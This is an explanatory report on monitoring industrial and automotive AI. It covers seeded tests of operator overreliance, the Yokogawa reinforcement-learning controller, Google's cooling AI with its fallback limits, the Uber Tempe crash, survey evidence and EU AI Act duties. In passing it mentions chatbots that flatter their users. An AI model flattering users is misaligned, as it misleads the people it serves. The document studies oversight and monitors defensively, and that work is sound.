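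The scores also predicted performance with real objects. The airport sent people through the checkpoint with hidden weapons or dummy bombs, and the screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding a hidden item were about one and a half times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's seeded score. But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real objects, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

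These screeners had no automated detection to rely on, so their tests measured vigilance, not reliance on AI. To measure overreliance, the inspection station would have to show a stored photograph of a cracked part with a recommendation to pass it. It would also have to show sound parts with the same recommendation, because otherwise inspectors could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The airport data lack this check because the system did not record false alarms in a usable form.

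The airport added images to 2.9% of bags. If the station inserted wrong recommendations at the same rate, its 400 uncertain cases a day would include about 12 tests, or four per shift. An inspector working five shifts a week would reach 100 tests in about five weeks and 214 in about eleven. If the AI's advice is otherwise wrong in 1% of cases, the tests would nearly quadruple the wrong advice that inspectors see. Inspectors would probably become more alert, which is useful, but they might also begin to distrust correct advice, so the plant should monitor underreliance too.

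In a control room, false advice about a live process could cause an accident, so such tests belong in a simulator or a replay of stored data that has no connection to the controls.

### Surveillance, gaming and extra alarms

The data that show whether an inspector had time to look at a photograph can also show who works slowly. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes the growing collection of data about workers, from office monitoring software to "smart warehouses". According to a 2024 report by the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), Amazon tracks warehouse workers daily, including time when they are not actively completing a task, and disciplines those who move too slowly. California fined the company nearly $6 million for not telling workers about quotas (SupplyChainBrain, *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*).

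Surveillance can also ruin the measurements. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports on a German study that found employers often penalise workers for disregarding AI recommendations, even when their own decisions led to better results. Inspectors who expect to be penalised will stop overriding the AI, and the plant will lose the information in their overrides.

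Reporting results by team removes much of the threat and gives a more precise estimate. An inspector who finds 80% of seeded defects in the long run will usually score between 60% and 100% on ten tests. Twelve such inspectors with ten tests each will usually have a combined score within seven percentage points of 80%. But if only one inspector works per shift, a report by shift identifies that person, so the plant should combine several shifts. Team averages can also hide someone who approves everything, as two participants in the Siemens experiment did. To address this, the plant could show individual results only to the inspector and a trainer, and require retraining only after enough tests. The plant and its workers should agree in advance who sees the data and how long the plant keeps them, and rule out using response times for pay or discipline.

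People start gaming a measure when it becomes a target. If the plant expects an override rate of 5%, operators can meet it by overriding at random, as operator B does. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their seeded scores, which gives screeners a reason to flag more bags. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), another summary of the Business Insider report, says Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses edited time records to hide working hours from the staffing system. Any model trained on such records will misjudge staffing needs. Measuring overreliance and underreliance together makes gaming harder, since a trick that improves one usually worsens the other. Removing rewards tied to the numbers also removes much of the motive.

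A live monitor of operators would also create more alarms. In the simulator tests, the Bayesian network identified 78% of failures and wrongly predicted failure in about 6% of successes. Failures made up 28% of those cases, so most of its warnings were right. If operators failed in only 1% of alarm situations, the same rates would produce seven or eight false warnings for each correct one, when the operator is busiest. The plant can avoid this by using interaction records mainly for a weekly review, where nobody has to respond within seconds. If it wants live warnings, it could send them to a supervisor who is free to help.

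## Case reports from plants, machines and vehicles

Few companies publish detailed records of how operators work with their AI. Most public information about successful systems comes from the companies that sell or use them, while most information about failures comes from accident investigators.

### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. Conventional controls ran most of the process, but operators of one distillation column still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. An AI component from the equipment maker Yokogawa now sets both valves. Yokogawa trained it by reinforcement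 learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results.

The training took place on a simulator. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Yokogawa vice president writes that about 30 learning trials are enough. Engineers then test the controller against historical and live data and check its connections to the alarm and safety systems. At Yokkaichi, the AI only gave advice for the next six months, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. According to material from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the design already confined the AI's output to the equipment's safe operating range during this advisory stage.

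The AI now controls the valves directly, but fixed rules still limit its output. The ordinary control system's alarms and interlocks (automatic safety trips) remain active, and operators can switch the AI off.

ENEOS Materials had decided beforehand that the test had to last at least 30 days to count as a success. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials later jointly announced that control had stayed stable over about a year, while outside temperatures varied by some 40 °C, and that the plant had formally adopted the system (Yokogawa, 2023). They also reported saving 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, a manager from ENEOS Materials said that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without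 problems caused by the model.

It is unclear whether a single model produced that record. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and counts this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both can be true only if they refer to different shutdowns. The number of versions matters for an assurance case because each version needs its own evidence.

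According to staff interviews on the same page, several operators phoned a colleague during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. So they had the means to stop it but weren't sure they had the authority, and a phone call adds to the response time in an emergency. It was also hard to judge whether the AI needed stopping, since an unfamiliar but correct action can look just like a fault.

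When the AI is switched off, someone also has to work the valves by hand again. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa executive says operators no longer need to do anything at this control point. After four years, some of them may never have controlled the column manually, so the plant should check that its operators can.

Limits on the output do not show whether the AI is in a situation it was never trained for. The Japanese agency's material describes another system, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, that must report "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the range the system was trained on. The designers also set a target for how often it may mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. The material gives no results for either design requirement.

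Yokogawa has since installed several AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that removes acid gases, with fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Cooling data centres

Google's cooling AI also began by only making recommendations, in 2016. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out and asked whether they could get the savings without manual work. Google then gave the AI direct control in several data centres. Every five minutes it receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effect of different combinations of settings, and selects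 the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

The AI first discards any action in which it has low confidence, then checks the rest against limits the operators have set. The local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older fixed rules take over.

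Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm, which DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested in two facilities. Several neural networks predict the effect of each possible action a on quantities such as water temperature. The controller discards the action if

μ(a) + α × σ(a) > u

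Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between the networks, α sets how cautious the controller is, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 7 °C, the average prediction is 6.8 °C, the spread is 0.3 °C and α is 1. The sum is 7.1 °C, so the controller rejects the action even though the average prediction is below the limit. This check works only if the networks' predictions are accurate, and they can all be wrong in the same way. The building's control system therefore checks each action separately and can change it. If no safe action remains, control returns to the fixed rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

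The experiments also had a better comparison than most company reports, because the AI and the fixed rules alternated on many days and so ran in similar weather. The AI saved about 9% of the energy at a university and 13% in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Google reported that savings in its data centres rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, but it compared the AI with the period before its introduction, so changes in weather, load or equipment could have contributed.

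It is hard to establish what became of Google's controller. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the energy efficiency of its data centres in 2025 but doesn't mention the AI. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that AI control of the airflow cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot region. The company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026).

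Distillation columns and data centres suit the Simplex architecture because ordinary instruments measure the liquid level or the temperature and an older control method can take over. Uber's test car in Tempe also had an independent safeguard, but it was switched off whenever the car drove itself.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

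| Time before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
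| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | – | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked the woman throughout, and the system reported no fault. But whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known direction. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

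Engineers use learned models for recognition, but failed recognition was only part of the problem here. A design rule also made the system ignore her earlier positions. With a different rule, it might have predicted her path even while misclassifying her. Uber changed the rule after the crash.

Engineers had also chosen the rules for braking. They worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the system held back braking for one second without alerting the operator. If braking at the permitted maximum could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. If the brakes had reached the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared at once, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph.

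The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were inactive while Uber's system drove. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, which suggests that the incompatibility was solvable.

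### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

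They also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a decline in vigilance closely related to automation bias. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had not prepared for such complacency and had made it more dangerous less than five months earlier by reducing the crew from two operators to one.

A camera in the car recorded the operator's face. Uber regularly reviewed video from the outward-facing cameras to improve its software, but according to the NTSB it rarely used its recordings to check on the operators. This operator had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

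There were several chances to intervene, with very different amounts of time:

| Signal | Who or what could have noticed it | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The classification of one object changes twice within 1.4 seconds | A monitor in the software | About 2 seconds before braking had to begin |
| The operator looks down for 26.5 seconds while driving | A gaze monitor, or a supervisor with live video | More than 20 minutes |
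| Operators work alone and managers rarely check the recordings | Uber's managers | Months |

The two seconds in the first row are calculated from the car's speed and its distance from the woman. At the second change, the car was about 80 metres from her. Within the system's braking limits, it needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, and it would have covered the remaining 39 metres in two seconds. That was enough time for the system to respond automatically. An alert at the same moment might have helped an operator who was watching the road, but one who was watching a video would first have had to look up and understand the scene. The actual alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for an operator to react.

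Such a monitor would have been practical only if it raised few false alarms. If the classifications of distant bushes and signs also change often, the car would have kept braking needlessly. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so its engineers could have replayed recorded trips to count how often the monitor would have triggered. The gaze monitor does not depend on such predictions about the road. The long glance occurred on the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor who saw it could have ended the trip.

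### Driver-assistance cases from 2026

The NTSB's most recent findings on drivers' reliance on automation concern Ford's BlueCruise, which steers, brakes and accelerates on highways while the driver watches the road. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) describes two crashes in which a Ford using the system drove into stopped vehicles. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. The navigation system probably distracted the San Antonio driver, and the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone.

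The findings reported by Skores show that the automation was in use and did not react, but not whether a learned model failed to recognise the stopped vehicles or a fixed rule kept the car from braking. The crashes are therefore better evidence about the supervision of drivers than about AI errors. Ford replied that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is consistent with the other findings, since a system can work as designed and still not stop for a parked car.

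AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports the NTSB vice chair's concern that some of these systems have difficulty detecting stationary objects, and that drivers can learn this only from the owner's manual. Manufacturers could have acted on this warning sign long before the crashes. In the car, the relevant signal was the driver's gaze, but the NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring missed glances away from the road.

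Even a good gaze monitor would have left the driver little time to stop. If it sounded an alert three seconds after the driver looked away, and the driver needed 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 75 mph would travel about 150 metres before braking and another 80 metres before stopping. The alert would therefore prevent a collision only if the driver had looked away at least 230 metres before the stopped vehicle. A monitor that detects repeated glances away from the road and ends hands-free driving after the first few would be more useful, because it could act minutes earlier.

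A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators must first establish whether the AI was in control. A Tesla ran into a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. But the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, so the death is not evidence of an AI failure (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The operator's account also differed from the records in Tempe, where she said she had been using the car's control tablet but its log showed no interaction.

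In another Tesla investigation, the US road-safety regulator is examining crashes in which the self-driving feature did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. It could seek a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. If the regulator confirms that the alerts were missing, the cars lacked an effective check on their operating conditions. Gradually thickening fog reduces the contrast of the camera images before it hides the road, so a monitor could probably warn the driver in time. Sudden glare would leave much less time for a warning.

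### Which cases become public

A good investigation can show in detail how a system failed. Any company that tracks moving objects can now check whether its software loses an object's history when the object's classification changes, without knowing how common that fault is. To estimate how often such systems fail, however, it would need to know how much they are used. Condon reports that the US regulator has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology in the past decade. That number is not enough to calculate a failure rate because it doesn't include the distance driven or the crashes that the regulator did not select.

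Failures that are caught before they cause harm are even harder to count. If an interlock at a chemical plant stops a bad valve setting, or a safety driver brakes in time, there is usually no accident to investigate. Some road crashes are also missing from the record. The NTSB notes that no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record crash data, so manufacturers often cannot report crashes properly.

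A long period without failures also doesn't prove that failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, and a system has had no serious failure in n years, the upper limit on that rate is about 3/n a year (at 95% confidence). For the four years at Yokkaichi, the limit is 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre without a violation of its limits. By the same calculation, the rate could be as high as about one violation every four weeks.

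Companies mainly publish their successes. Nearly everything known about the Yokkaichi controller comes from its maker and its user, and Yokogawa sponsored the most recent account. The project used government reliability guidelines to verify the AI, but a manager from each company had sat on the committee that wrote them. That probably made the guidelines more practical, but it also made the check less independent.

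Selection can inflate the figures even if every company reports honestly. Suppose 20 plants try a controller that really saves 5%, and measured savings vary with weather and load, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be about 24%, and the plant that measured it is the most likely to publicize its result. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. The best-known figure, Google's 2016 result, has also become less precise in retelling. Uptime Institute gives it as a reduction of up to 40%, whereas MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) describes savings of around 40%.

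Accidents attract attention for reasons other than what can be learned from them. The crash in Katy became national news partly because Tesla was preparing to sell cars without steering wheels. Companies also have an interest in how an accident looks in hindsight. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact in Tempe. Engineers who know exactly what went wrong can usually make a system handle that case, so Uber's claim is hard to judge without knowing how often the new software brakes unnecessarily.

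A deployer can collect better evidence from its own plant by recording every interlock trip, automatic switch to the fallback and operator stop, along with the AI's hours in control and the model version. If operators stopped the AI 12 times in 6,000 hours, and engineers judge that three of those stops prevented harm, the estimated rate is one prevented failure per 2,000 hours. With only three events, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

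## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Accident reports and company announcements each describe one system. Surveys and interviews cover more workplaces, including ones with no publicly known failures, and can reveal difficulties that companies would not announce. However, they record how well people believe their monitoring works, which may differ from how well it actually works.

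### How many models are monitored, and by whom

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 machine learning practitioners in 11 countries. It cites an earlier study which found that most models in production were not monitored, and that monitoring, where it existed, tended to focus on inputs. That finding covers production models in general, so it is weak evidence of the share of factories that monitor theirs.

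A survey of 91 people gives only rough percentages. Even with a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. People who agree to answer questions about monitoring are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so such surveys may overstate how common monitoring is.

It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and for acting on the results. According to Rao and colleagues, participants at the workshops behind the NIST report repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, who should fix the problems found, and who has the power to act. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues write that decisions about monitoring require data scientists, software and operations engineers, domain experts, system owners and managers to work together. At the inspection station, the supplier might see the model's scores, the quality department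 the complaints, and the IT department the uptime. Each could reasonably assume that another would notice a rise in missed defects.

### What NIST's workshops found

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. At the largest workshop, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. The comments may therefore reflect researchers' concerns more than those of people who run AI systems every day.

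Participants complained that they lacked good data with known correct answers. They also asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when a system departed from it. Without a baseline from commissioning, the inspection station's owner could not tell whether missing 40 defects a day was normal.

Participants also found logs hard to combine, because parts of a system often run on different machines. They asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection. Plants that isolate their control networks have this problem, because a supplier's online monitoring service cannot reach a model there.

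One participant said it may be "unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report found little guidance on how to report or respond to monitoring findings. Participants also said that companies had few incentives to report incidents, that monitoring was expensive, and that qualified staff were hard to find.

The report identifies more gaps in monitoring human factors than in any other category. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use a system, and how their reactions affect it. They doubted that automatic requests for feedback would help, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Asking inspectors to explain every override on a screen could have the same problem.

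The report focuses on generative AI, but its findings about labels, logs and responses to anomalies apply to factories with little change. Some of its human-factors findings do not apply, because they are about chatbots that flatter their users or about members of the public who share private information. The report's emphasis on people therefore applies only partly to plant operators.

### Engineers who have to specify a monitor

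*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about what makes it hard to write requirements for a monitor. The researchers, at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, spoke to each person for 60 to 90 minutes. Eight came from five companies, in telecommunications, car manufacturing, automated driving, industrial cameras and deep learning for connected devices. The other two were academics who had worked in industry.

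The researchers grouped 77 statements about monitors into themes and discussed the themes with 13 researchers from a joint project with industry. Three of the 13 had also been interviewed, so this check was not fully independent.

Four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they had no failure model, meaning an account of how a fault inside the component leads to a system failure. One of them explained that this was sometimes because the supplier did not want to reveal the details, not because of a technical limit. A deployer can negotiate this before buying, for example by requiring access to confidence scores.

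Five interviewees had trouble choosing what the monitor should measure and where to set its limits. They did not know how the model's confidence related to its accuracy, so they could not say what confidence level was high enough. Heyn and colleagues recommend establishing that relation before using confidence in a monitor. For the inspection station, engineers could do this by running the model on labelled parts and counting how often it is wrong at each confidence level.

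Monitors also use computing capacity, which is scarce in a car, and a monitor that slows the car's computer can make the whole system miss its deadlines. One engineer suggested running the monitor on a separate device, and also said that a second check reduces the share of real objects the system detects. The same reduction occurred when researchers added a checker to the simulated train.

Another interviewee objected that companies shift all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which might allow a simpler and faster monitor. Suppose a system may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. If engineers assume nothing about the model, the monitor must catch 9,999 of every 10,000 obstacles. If they can show that the model misses only one in 100, the monitor has to catch 99% of those misses. This target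 looks much easier, but the obstacles that the model misses are probably the hardest to detect. The engineers would also need to keep checking that the model misses no more than one in 100.

*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), a master's thesis written with the automotive supplier Veoneer, describes the earlier stage of this work. The difficulties it reports also include poor communication and different understandings of what "runtime" means. The two publications should count as one study, since both rest on ten interviews and the same four people wrote or supervised them.

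Ten interviews are enough to discover difficulties but not to show how common they are. If a difficulty affects a quarter of companies, there is a 24% chance that none of five randomly chosen companies has it (0.75⁵). One person can also shape the results. Five of the eight quotations about monitors in the paper's results come from the same engineer in automated driving.

### What researchers study and what practitioners use

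A 2025 literature review by Naveed and colleagues is broader, but it counts publications rather than workplaces. They analysed 100 formal papers and 36 grey literature sources, such as company websites, blogs and tool manuals. About a third of the grey sources were preprints and a few were theses, so the grey literature is only a rough guide to industrial practice. The review excludes large language models, which makes it a useful complement to NIST's report.

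Model performance, data drift and anomalies were among the most commonly monitored aspects in the 136 sources. Data drift made up 26% of the monitored aspects in grey literature and 18% in formal papers. Only one source discussed monitoring business value, user engagement or environmental impact. Privacy and trust appeared in just a few sources, all formal papers.

Grey sources gave declining performance as a reason for monitoring about twice as often as formal papers did. Formal papers gave safety violations as a reason more often, partly because many of them concern vehicles, robots and other physical systems.

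Grey sources mentioned missing labels nearly three times as often as the formal papers did, yet their tools depended more on labels. About 52% of the formal papers described monitoring that works without labels, compared with 36% of the grey sources. A plant that buys a monitoring product because it lacks labels could therefore find that some of the product's main functions require them.

The two reviews by the same group differ sharply on how many sources monitor concept drift. The tables in the 2025 review list 17, but the 2026 review found only two among 94. One likely reason is that the later review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, unless there was evidence of real deployment. Concept-drift detection may be much more common in research papers than in working systems. The mix of technologies also changed, with more than half of the later review's sources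 covering generative AI. Also, five of the 17 earlier sources only compared data distributions, which cannot establish concept drift without correct answers.

Few sources report tests of monitoring in actual use. The 2025 review classified 18 of its 136 sources as industrial evaluations, a category that also includes surveys of practitioners. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One vendor says its product helps teams resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but provides no formal evaluation.

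Evidence on industrial equipment is especially scarce. The 2026 review cites one evaluation in manufacturing and one source on models that run on devices at the edge of a network, such as those built into cameras. Most of its evidence comes from models on central servers, where computing power is plentiful and engineers can easily collect logs.

### Where the sources agree and where they differ

NIST's participants, the Swedish interviewees and both reviews describe trouble choosing metrics or thresholds, and a lack of suitable standards or guidelines. NIST's report and the reviews also describe a lack of correct answers to check outputs against. These sources cover generative AI, older kinds of machine learning and safety-critical vehicles, so the difficulties are probably not specific to one technology. Drawing on earlier interview studies, Leest and colleagues report that established monitoring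 methods serve practitioners well for ordinary software, but that studies of machine learning operations consistently identify monitoring as a significant challenge.

NIST's workshops and its 87 papers differ most in how much attention they give to people. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from the papers, while security made up a larger share of the excerpts. NIST's own list of categories could have prompted some of these comments, but participants at the largest workshop drew up their own categories before they saw NIST's.

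The 2025 review shows the same lack of research on people. Its tables list dozens of metrics, but none measures how often operators override the model or how long they take to respond. The closest metrics are usage frequency, session length and user satisfaction, which suit a consumer product better than an inspection station. Preventing alert fatigue was a goal in only one of the 136 sources, although the 2026 review lists badly set thresholds and the resulting fatigue among the main challenges.

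The 2026 review also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alarms. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the steps that software already handles. This may be partly because a new detector is easier to test than a new way of working. A researcher can run a detector on stored data within days. But a participant at NIST's workshops complained that approval for field studies could take months, even for studies exempt from the usual human-subjects review.

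### Why practitioners' reports cannot show that monitoring works

Practitioners notice false alarms because they have to deal with them, but they may never learn of a failure that the monitor missed. Suppose a drift detector raises 20 alarms in a year, 18 of them false, and misses three of the five harmful changes. The team would know about all 18 false alarms, but would learn of the three missed changes only if customers complained and someone traced the complaints to the model. In an interview, the team would probably describe the detector as too sensitive, although it missed most of the harmful changes.

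A team may have no complaints because its monitor detects nothing. An inspection station's chart of rejected parts can stay flat while more defects escape, so a manager who watched only that chart would honestly report that all was well.

Survey questions can also be ambiguous. The table shows how a truthful "yes" can hide a problem, and which records one could check for a better answer.

| Question | What a truthful "yes" may mean | Better evidence |
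|---|---|---|
| Do you monitor the model? | The IT department tracks uptime | A list of the quantities measured and how often |
| Does the monitor work? | It has raised no false alarms | The share of deliberately introduced faults that it detected |
| Is someone responsible? | A document names a department | The time from recent alarms to the first action |
| Do operators check the AI's advice? | Their instructions tell them to | The share of seeded wrong recommendations that they rejected |

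A company that assesses itself has an interest in the result. One of NIST's participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Another pointed out that outside evaluations are often one-off, so they can miss a decline that begins afterward.

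## What laws and standards require

NIST's workshop participants kept asking who should monitor an AI system and who should act on the results. The EU AI Act of 2024 settles part of this by dividing the work between the deployer and the provider, which develops an AI system and puts its name on it. Most of their duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes many industrial components.

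### When an industrial component is high-risk

An AI component in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act (or is itself such a product), and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" as a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

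If the inspection station checks phone covers for scratches, its model is clearly not high-risk. Brake parts are harder to classify, because a missed crack can endanger a driver. But the camera is part of the inspection machine, not of the brake or the car, so the station probably still falls outside the high-risk class. The brake maker is still responsible for defective parts under other laws. Safety engineers begin with the possible harm, but classification under the Act depends on the product that contains the AI, so a component can be very important for safety and still carry no monitoring duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples, but they predate the new definition and, as Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out, create no new obligations.

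A clearer case is a learned component that decides when to open the relief valve of a chemical reactor. Its purpose is to prevent an explosion, and EU law on pressure equipment requires outside assessment of such protective devices.

The Act also lists uses of AI that are high-risk regardless of the product the AI is in. They include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A plant that uses AI to score its inspectors from their response times could therefore have a high-risk system even if no AI on its production line is high-risk.

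The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late. The current dates are:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| The Machinery Regulation applies | 20 January 2027 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans is due | 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk duties begin for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
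| High-risk duties begin for safety components of products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation apply | By 2 August 2028 |

The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reporting formally took effect in August 2026, since the Omnibus did not postpone them. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies those systems does not apply yet, so in practice they probably bind nobody before December 2027.

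Systems of a type and model already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus leaves open whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a company that retrains a model to correct drift takes on all the duties, which could discourage companies from monitoring for drift and correcting it.

### Logging

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems. The provider of a relief-valve controller, for example, has to work out what the logs should contain.

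The appliedAI Institute in Germany suggests recording inputs, outputs, time stamps, expected outputs, changes that users make, and violations of performance limits. Such a log would cover most of what the station needs to record for each case, but it would not show whether an operator looked at the evidence before agreeing.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs are not enough for compliance where people and AI work together. These logs typically hold inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. The paper proposes also recording when authority passed between person and machine, when someone checked the output, how they resolved a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a court case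 about an airline's chatbot, so it does not show that the extra records would prevent failures in a plant.

However, evidence from operating records supports the diagnosis. Two operators can have the same override rate even though one removes errors and the other adds them, and a log of system events cannot show which is which. Even a detailed interaction log cannot show this until someone checks a sample of their decisions.

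### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

Knowing about a bias does little to prevent it. No experiment described earlier shows that a warning alone helps operators catch wrong advice, whereas heatmaps did help the Siemens inspectors. Article 14 also mentions only overreliance, although the inspectors without heatmaps erred mostly by overruling correct outputs. Stern warnings from a provider could make operators distrust good advice more often.

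Article 14 also sets no response time. In the earlier reactor example, a stop button would let the operator intervene, but five seconds too late to prevent the harm. Providers would do better to demonstrate oversight with a timed simulator test that includes wrong advice, although the article does not require one.

### The deployer's duties

Once the system is in use, Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for several things:

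- It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system on the basis of them.
- It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work.

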